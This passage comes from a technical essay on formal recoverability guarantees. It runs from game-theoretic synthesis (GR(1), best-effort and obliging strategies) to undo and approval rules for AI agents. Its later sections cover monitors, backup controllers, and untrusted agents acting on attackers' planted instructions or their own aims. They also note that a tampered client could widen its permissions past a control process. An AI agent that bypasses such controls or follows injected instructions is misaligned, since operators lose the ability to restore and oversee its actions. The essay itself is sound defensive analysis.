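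Majumdar and colleagues instead require that, at every point in the strategy, the environment still has some way of fulfilling its assumptions. For the door, this means that AG EF open, the formula for possible return applied to the environment's task, holds on the graph of the robot's strategy. Leaning for ever violates this condition, while trying the door does not. The search needs four nested fixed points instead of three, but its worst-case time is still quadratic. In the maze, it finds the strategy of waiting for the obstacle to pass.

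This repair keeps the robot from causing the failure, but it doesn't ensure that the door opens. Suppose a guard has opened the door every day for years and stops once a robot is waiting there. The guard *could* still open it, so the robot's strategy passes the test. But the assumption is now false, so the specification no longer requires a return.

### When the assumption turns out to be wrong

A system may behave badly after an assumption fails, even if it did nothing to cause the failure. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at the same time. If 100 or more arrive at once, the specification counts as satisfied whatever the system does next, so it may stop serving planes entirely.

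Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, revise the specification after such an event. They weaken the assumptions until these allow the event, and weaken the guarantees only as far as needed for a strategy to exist. In one example, an arbiter gives two devices access to a shared connection and must not grant access while inactive. The original specification assumed that the arbiter was always active. After a single inactive moment, an earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule about granting access. Weakening the assumption to "active infinitely often" keeps all four guarantees. Across their five case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

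The robot's owner could make the same repair after assuming that the door is always open and then finding it shut. Under the weaker assumption, the robot could still guarantee GF home, but not a return from C in one step or by any other deadline. No later observation can prompt another repair, because no finite record can refute "open infinitely often", however long the door stays shut. The same is true of fairness.

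*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents algorithms that infer new assumptions to make an impossible specification achievable. For L, one such assumption would be that the lift never goes down. This would make the return from L provable without making the lift any safer. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed rather than because they describe the environment.

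Bloem and colleagues also report a proposal by Li and colleagues for controllers with a human operator. The controller monitors the environment for behavior that could make the controller fail, and alerts the operator at least a set number of steps before a possible failure. In the lift example, the robot would have to call the operator before the ride, since nobody can fetch it from the cellar.

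### Best-effort strategies

When no strategy is certain to succeed, synthesis tools usually report that the specification is unrealizable and produce no strategy. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, argued that some strategies are still better than others. The real environment may be random or even helpful, and the model may allow moves that the real environment can't make.

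Suppose that the robot at C can also give up and roll into a storeroom with no way out. Whether it gets home depends on its strategy and on the door:

| Robot's strategy | Door never opens | Opens at the third try | Opens at the eleventh try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying | fails | gets home | gets home |
| Try ten times, then give up | fails | gets home | fails |
| Give up at once | fails | fails | fails |

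All three strategies fail against the worst environment, so we can't compare them by whether they force a return, but we can compare where else they succeed. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment the other does, and at least one more. Here each strategy dominates the ones below it. A strategy is *best-effort*, or *admissible*, if no strategy dominates it. "Keep trying" is best-effort, but giving up after any fixed number of tries is not.

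Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, give an equivalent test that does not require comparing all strategies. They call a situation winning if the agent can force success from there, losing if success is impossible, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort if its value is never lower than the situation allows. For the task of reaching home, H and S are winning (return can be forced), C and L are pending (return is possible but cannot be forced), and the cellar is losing (return is impossible).

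One can therefore build a best-effort strategy from two searches that the robot's owner may have run already. Where the robot can force a return, it follows the strategy for doing so. Elsewhere, it follows a shortest path home, which works only if the environment cooperates. If the robot reaches a state along the way from which it can force a return, it switches to the first strategy.

In a paper subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", Aminof and colleagues prove that finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis, when goals and assumptions are written as linear-time formulas. The best previous upper bound was quadruply exponential. Some papers on planning use *LTLf*, a linear-time logic on finite paths, which suits tasks that end. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), the problem is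 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but only EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that a method designed for such domains is much faster than the general one and feasible in practice.

A best-effort strategy always exists, even in the cellar, where every strategy is equally useless, so the fact that an agent follows one is no evidence that it can return. The definition also sets no limit on delay. If the robot may wait at C, waiting a year before its first try is also best-effort, because in some environment the door opens only after the robot has waited a year.

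More seriously, the definition doesn't rank risks. Suppose the robot is at a junction and must go to either the door or the lift. In one environment the door never opens and the lift goes up, and in another the door opens and the lift goes down. Neither choice dominates the other, so taking the lift counts as best effort, even though it could leave the robot in the cellar and waiting at the door could not.

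An assumption about the environment can settle whether the robot should choose the door or the lift. Aminof and colleagues compare strategies only across environments that satisfy the assumption, and they require that the environment be able to satisfy it whatever the agent does. Assuming the people in the building will open the door infinitely often, the robot can guarantee its return by going to the door. Every best-effort strategy must then guarantee return, which rules out the lift.

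The assumption has to restrict the environments in which strategies are compared. Writing it into the goal as "if the assumption holds, the robot gets home" can allow strategies that are certain to fail when the assumption holds. Aminof and colleagues show this with a droid that loads boxes at a space port. The port will dismantle the droid if it stops loading while boxes remain, or if boxes remain when the ship leaves. If only environments that follow these rules are compared, the droid starts loading. If the rules are written into the goal instead, a strategy that starts by idling can also be best-effort, because idling does better in some environment that breaks the rules, even though the port is certain to dismantle the idling droid under the actual rules.

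When only success counts, a strategy that is certain to succeed is never dominated, so it also counts as *best effort*. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) shows that this changes when the agent also wants to keep a cost low, such as the number of steps it takes. Undominated strategies can then be too optimistic. For example, a robot with a certain five-step route home might gamble on a door that could get it home in one step, and no strategy would dominate the gamble. The paper therefore looks for strategies that are both undominated and certain to succeed.

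### Guaranteeing one thing and keeping another possible

If a robot's return cannot be guaranteed, its owner may still want a guarantee that it never becomes lost. This means that at every point on every path the robot might take, some path back must still exist.

*Obliging games* have this form. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, define them with a strong and a weak objective. A strategy wins *graciously* if every path that can arise under it satisfies the strong objective and if, at every point, the path so far has some continuation under the same strategy that satisfies the weak one. For the robot, one can choose

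- strong objective: G ¬cellar (never enter the cellar)
- weak objective: GF home (return again and again).

At S, the robot can meet this demand by walking home and staying there. At C, it can do so by trying the door until it gets through and then staying home. This meets the demand even if the door stays shut forever, because the robot never enters the cellar and after every failure the next try could succeed. At L, the robot cannot meet the demand, because the lift may take it to the cellar.

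In this building, the weak objective alone would give the same answers, because no path leads home from the cellar. The strong objective would matter if a caretaker sometimes fetched robots from the cellar but the damp there ruined their motors.

Hausmann and Piterman turn the problem into an ordinary game that shows why C passes. The robot's side proposes a complete future that satisfies both objectives, such as "the door opens and the robot stays at home". The environment may depart from it at any of its own moves, and the robot's side must then propose a new future from there. At C, it can always do so. If the environment departs infinitely often, only the strong objective has to hold, and the path C, C, C, … satisfies it. After a ride down to the cellar, the robot's side has no such future to propose. They also show that the memory a gracious strategy needs grows only linearly with the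 size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were generally exponential.

GR(1) has an extension of this kind too. People often specify systems through use cases, which describe what should be *possible*, but ordinary GR(1) can only express what must happen on every path. *GR(1)\** (Amram, Maoz and Pistiner, 2021) adds existential guarantees, with the same worst-case synthesis time as GR(1). With this extension, the robot's specification has one guarantee for every path, "never enter the cellar", and one existential guarantee, "some path still leads home".

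Such a specification describes C accurately, because it implies neither that the door will open nor that it is likely to. It also rules out a robot that could go home but never does, because the robot's own strategy must be able to produce a path home. But it allows some strange strategies, such as watching the door and going through only after seeing it open ten minutes in a row. A path home always remains possible under this strategy, but if the door is open only every other minute, the robot never goes home.

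Adding the conditional guarantee closes this gap. The strong objective then becomes

G ¬cellar ∧ (GF open → GF home),

and the weak objective becomes GF open ∧ GF home. The robot that waits for ten open minutes fails, because the door can be open infinitely often without its ever going home. The robot that leans against the door for ever fails as well, because it leaves no future in which the door opens. A robot that keeps trying the door until it gets through, and then stays at home, meets the whole demand from C.

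## What a recoverability guarantee for an AI agent has to state

People who let an AI agent work on their files often reassure themselves that there is an undo command. An undo command is evidence for EF home, because it means that some course of events puts everything back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested several such commands and call their existence "an insufficient justification for autonomy". A short argument leads to the same conclusion:

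1. People rely on a recoverability guarantee when something has gone wrong.
2. By then, chance and other people are making choices that neither the agent nor its owner can make for them.
3. If the agent cannot force a return, every path home includes at least one of those choices.
4. EF home therefore gives nobody a reason to rely on the return unless they know something more about those choices.

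Premise 3 follows from the definitions if the agent sees the whole state. If some path home contained only the agent's own choices, the agent could force a return by following it.

Premise 1 concerns return after something has gone wrong. A robot also goes back to its charger on ordinary evenings, but its owner depends on the guarantee mainly when something goes wrong, and whatever went wrong may also affect the way back. A power cut that stops the robot may also lock the door on its route, and an attacker who misleads a software agent may also delete the backups. The door's record on ordinary days can therefore overstate the robot's chance of returning after a failure.

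Premise 2 applies only to choices that nobody has committed to. If a porter has promised to open the door by the third try, or an operator is on call to restore files, the modeller can include that commitment, and the return may then be forced.

The argument shows that possible return is too weak to rely on when others affect the outcome, but not that every agent needs a forced return.

### Objections

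Most environments are not hostile. Colleagues rarely delete each other's backups, and planning as if they would can make an agent useless. Forced return therefore shouldn't be required everywhere, but that doesn't make EF home sufficient. A guarantee that depends on the colleagues' goodwill should state it as a separate assumption so that somebody can check it. Software agents also face opponents. Waghmare and Sufi use 949 recorded runs in which somebody had planted malicious instructions in the data that the agent read, and the attack reached its goal in 47 of them.

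A second worry is that requiring forced return may forbid nearly every useful action, and the available figures support it. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated only 31 (15%) as fully restorable by whoever makes the call. Under their approval rule, a person must approve any action that is not fully restorable in this way. Of the 770 successful recorded runs without an attack, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. In the planning benchmarks of Canonaco and colleagues, only a fifth of the actions have a proven limit on the cost of undoing them, although the search left many of the others undecided.

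The owner can sometimes change the environment instead of accepting a weaker notion of return. For example, saving a copy of a private file first makes overwriting it reversible. In the recorded runs without an attack, however, saving copies first would have removed only one of 1,904 prompts.

A forced return is also only as reliable as the model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 90% for a proof that the robot gets home within 100 steps, and about 37% for a proof covering 1,000 steps. For a return without a deadline, the bound falls to zero. This is a strong reason to prefer a return within a few steps, even over an eventual return that is certain in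 the model.

Checking EF home is still useful because it takes little compute and, if the model is complete, a failure after any possible outcome of an action is a sound reason to refuse that action. In the same planning benchmarks, an agent that refused only provably irreversible actions would still allow 92% of all actions, many of which have no proof of a reliable way back. Permitting an action therefore requires a stronger notion of return.

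### Matching the notion to whoever decides

How much stronger the notion has to be depends on who or what makes the choices on the way home.

| Who or what decides | Weakest notion that suffices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone, with one result per action | Possible return | Moving a file back in a folder that nobody else can change |
| Chance with known odds | Return with a stated probability | Repeating an upload over a link that fails one time in ten |
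| Chance with unknown odds | Return under fairness, if the odds of success stay above some positive limit | Calling a server that is sometimes too busy to answer |
| Other users | Return on a stated condition about their behaviour | Editing a document that colleagues lock and later release |
| An attacker | Forced return | Restoring files from a copy that the attacker cannot reach |

An owner who knows nothing about the other users should treat them as attackers. A weaker guarantee than a forced return may be enough against an attacker if the agent can act unpredictably, as in the game of hide or run, but only if the attacker cannot see the agent's moves in time to respond.

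Most real tasks fall under several rows. An agent that restores files over an unreliable network while someone tries to stop it faces both chance and an opponent. The rPATL formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P≥0.99 [F home] covers this case. It is true if the agent has a strategy that reaches home with probability at least 0.99 whatever the opponent does, given the stated odds for the network.

### Whose ability counts

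Every formula for forced return specifies which players must be able to force it. With a human operator, there are three possibilities: the agent can force a return, the operator can, or the two can do it together. Three versions of the robot's door illustrate these cases.

| The robot is at C | ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home | ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home | ⟨⟨robot, operator⟩⟩F home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has a badge that opens the door | true | false | true |
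| The operator can carry the robot inside | false | true | true |
| The operator can hold the door open for the robot to drive through | false | false | true |

In the first two buildings, one member of the pair can force a return alone. In the third, both are needed, because the operator has to hold the door while the robot drives through. "The robot and its operator can get it home" is true of all three, but the buildings differ once the robot or the operator has failed. A crashed robot can get home only where the operator can carry it, and a robot whose operator is asleep can get home only where it has a badge.

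An agent that its owner does not trust belongs on the environment's side. The formula then has to hold for everything the agent might do, whether because of a fault, an attacker's instructions or aims of its own. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home can be true while the agent's very next action could make it false, unless the model includes that action. For an agent with long-term access, the owner needs

⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F home,

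which means that the operator can keep the system for ever in states from which the operator can force a return. The operator's strategy may include refusing the agent's requests. But the model must give the agent every move it can really make before the operator responds. If it can delete a thousand files between two glances at the screen, a model in which the two take turns file by file proves nothing.

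Waghmare and Sufi make the choice of player explicit by rating each action for a *principal*, the actor whose existing permissions the recovery would use. The same action can therefore have different ratings for different principals. If only an administrator can restore a deleted folder, the deletion may be fully restorable for the administrator but not for the agent.

### Five classes of reversibility

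The ratings use a five-class scale, and each class has a default rule for the agent. The last column gives the classes as notions of return.

| Class | Criterion | Default rule | Nearest notion of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside | Act | No return needed |
| R1 | A full record of the old state exists, the principal can write it back alone, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Forced return |
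| R2 | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Bounded return to a wider home |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Return that depends on others or has no bound |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | No return |

The 536 tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. In draft ratings written with AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi rated 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

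An R4 rating doesn't prove that EF home fails, because R4 is also the default for any call the software doesn't recognise. In one experiment, a database update rated R4 was reversible because somebody had saved the old values.

The most instructive experiment is about a file that an agent edits and a colleague may edit afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file:

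| Method | No later edit | Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague edits the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved file | restores the file | erases the colleague's work | erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | restores the file | stops | stops |
| Remove only the agent's change by merging | restores the file | removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | stops |

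All four versions gave the same result in every case. If home means "the file as it was before the agent's edit", putting back the saved file always succeeds, even when it destroys the colleague's work. A better home is the file without the agent's edit but with everything that others have added since. Home then depends on how the environment has changed since the edit, so the model has to record those changes. With this home, merging works if the colleague edited another paragraph, but none of the three methods works if the agent and the colleague edited the same line.

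A similar problem occurred in tests with Git, a system that records successive versions of files. An agent committed a change, a contributor then committed another, and somebody applied the usual undo, which goes back one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another test, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record of an unfinished merge. These results show that the R1 rating of Git's commit tool was too simple.

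Recovery can also depend on software the agent did not choose. In tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the tested browsers restored text from a richer editor.

Each successful test shows one way to return, so it establishes possible return. It cannot establish forced return, partly because the experiments ran all edits one after another, and nobody saved the file during a restoration. A single failure refutes the claim that a particular method forces a return.

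The study also estimated when an approval rule would stop an agent, using 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent has read data, the rule treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have stopped the agent before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that asks before every change would have done so in 18. The stricter rule would have added only nine prompts in 1,209 runs without an attack. Its whole advantage over the simpler rule comes from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. These results do not establish any form of return, since a prompt only gives someone the chance to prevent an action.

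### Returning to the right saved state

A recoverability guarantee has to cover which saved state is restored, as well as whether it is restored exactly. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that has an approved version of a document, saves a newer version that fails a required check, and then breaks down. Restarting would repeat approved work, and restoring the newest version would bring back the rejected one. They define recoverability as the ability to select a saved state and a next action that the current evidence and rules support, or to stop the agent from continuing automatically. Home is then the set of states that the current evidence and rules support, and it can shrink when an approval expires.

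Zhang and Liu constructed four scripted cases of this kind and 20 in which a language model had written the documents. In all 24, a system that always restored the newest version chose the rejected one, while a system that followed the recorded approvals chose the approved one. Both restored their chosen versions exactly, and every final document passed its checks, because later repairs had fixed the rejected versions. The cases were built to separate the two rules, so the result doesn't show how often the error happens in practice, but it does show that checking only the final document can miss it.

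When the newest version was also the approved one, the two systems saved the same amount of work. After a failure at the eighth step, restarting took eight extra actions, while restoring took one.

Another experiment used 18 cases, each run twice. In six cases, the rules required the agent to continue. In another six, all the approvals had expired. In the remaining six, an earlier call might already have had an outside effect that a retry could duplicate. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs. Without the cases that required the agent to continue, a system that always stopped would also have got a perfect score.

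This experiment also treated the agent's side of the software as an opponent. A separate process controlled the state, and 84 attempts to bypass it failed. But a tampered client could start that process with wider permissions and cause an effect the intended policy did not allow. Comparing the record with an independent copy of the policy revealed the violation afterwards but did not undo it.

The restoration tests establish a forced return to a chosen snapshot when nobody else interferes. In that setting, any return that is possible can also be forced. A correct refusal establishes that the agent does not continue from an unsupported state, which can be valuable, but the agent may have stopped without returning.

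### Asking a person first

Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent should ask a human before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget, meaning a known maximum cost of restoring the earlier state. A shopping agent could add an item to the cart on its own but would have to ask before placing an order. A finite strong budget establishes bounded return, which the file and browser tests cannot do, but only within the planning model. The experiments computed budgets for benchmark actions, without a working agent or human reviewers.

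Asking a human lets somebody who can accept the loss decide whether to risk it, but it does not make the order easier to return. If the human approves, the guarantee no longer covers the action, and the record should show that.

### Guarantees with a world model and a verifier

The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call *guaranteed safe AI* could accommodate a full recoverability guarantee. Its *world model* describes how the agent's actions affect the world, its *specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and its *verifier* shows how far the agent satisfies the specification in the model.

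Formally, the world model assigns to every state and action a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the agent observes. For the robot's door, this set could contain every chance of opening between 0.01 and 0.5. The agent's policy depends only on its past observations and actions, so it cannot make use of facts that the agent does not see. The specification gives each combination of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. For recoverability, this could be

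the lowest probability of reaching home within n steps, over every behaviour that the model allows.

The verifier would then have to prove that this number is at least, say, 0.99. Dalrymple and colleagues mention conditions on the probability of reaching certain states as possible specifications, though they don't single out return. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours and a proof that covers each one. The proof must then hold for an unhelpful colleague as well as a helpful one, which rules out the collaborative reading of EF home.

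The framework also includes a backup system, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would not be safe. A monitor checks whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and if not, the trustworthy backup takes over and moves to a safe state. In terms of the earlier formulas, the backup must be able to force a return, and the main controller must stay in states from which the backup can do so. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is sensible because the backup takes over precisely when the main model has turned out to be wrong.

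One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply seems incomplete, because a model accurate enough for an AI system to plan with may be too complicated for people to check. They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage for recoverability, where the usual mistake is to leave the assumptions out.

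Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, to put the approach into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and put more into general tools for modelling and proof, because AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) describes the revised plan, under which the programme had moved £18 million to the tools. Ammann, the programme's new director, thought it less likely than before that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through such verification.

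ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and moved the focus to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to reach a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup as one of the applications, but the programme is not currently building a recoverability guarantee for general-purpose agents.

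The new focus may still help with part of the problem. ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send bits through wires can attack only a bounded set of points. If so, a model could in principle include all of the attacker's moves, which a proof of forced return requires. Some of the projects aim to contain AI agents, and a proof that an agent cannot reach the backups would support the claim that its operator can restore them. That proof would not cover a leaked message, because nobody can make its readers forget it.

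### What a complete statement contains

A complete guarantee specifies home, who moves, the assumptions about the environment, what the players responsible for the return can see, and a bound on probability, time or cost. For an agent that edits a shared document, the statement could be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Home | The document without the agent's edit and with everything that others have added since |
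| Who moves | The operator must get home with a restoration tool. The agent, colleagues and the network are the environment. |
| Assumptions | The tool saved the whole document before the edit, and the agent cannot change the copy. Nobody edits the same lines or changes the document during restoration, and no outsider sees the edit. Each try at restoration succeeds with probability at least 0.9, whatever happened before. |
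| What the operator sees | Every version of the document and who wrote it |
| Bound | At most three tries, with a probability of success of at least 0.999, for 30 days after the edit |

Under these assumptions, the operator's guarantee is ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ P≥0.999 [F≤3 home], counting each try as one step. Each try fails with probability at most 0.1, so three independent tries all fail with probability at most 0.1³ = 0.001. If the agent could delete the saved copy, the operator could no longer guarantee a return against an untrusted agent, although EF home would still be true while the copy existed.
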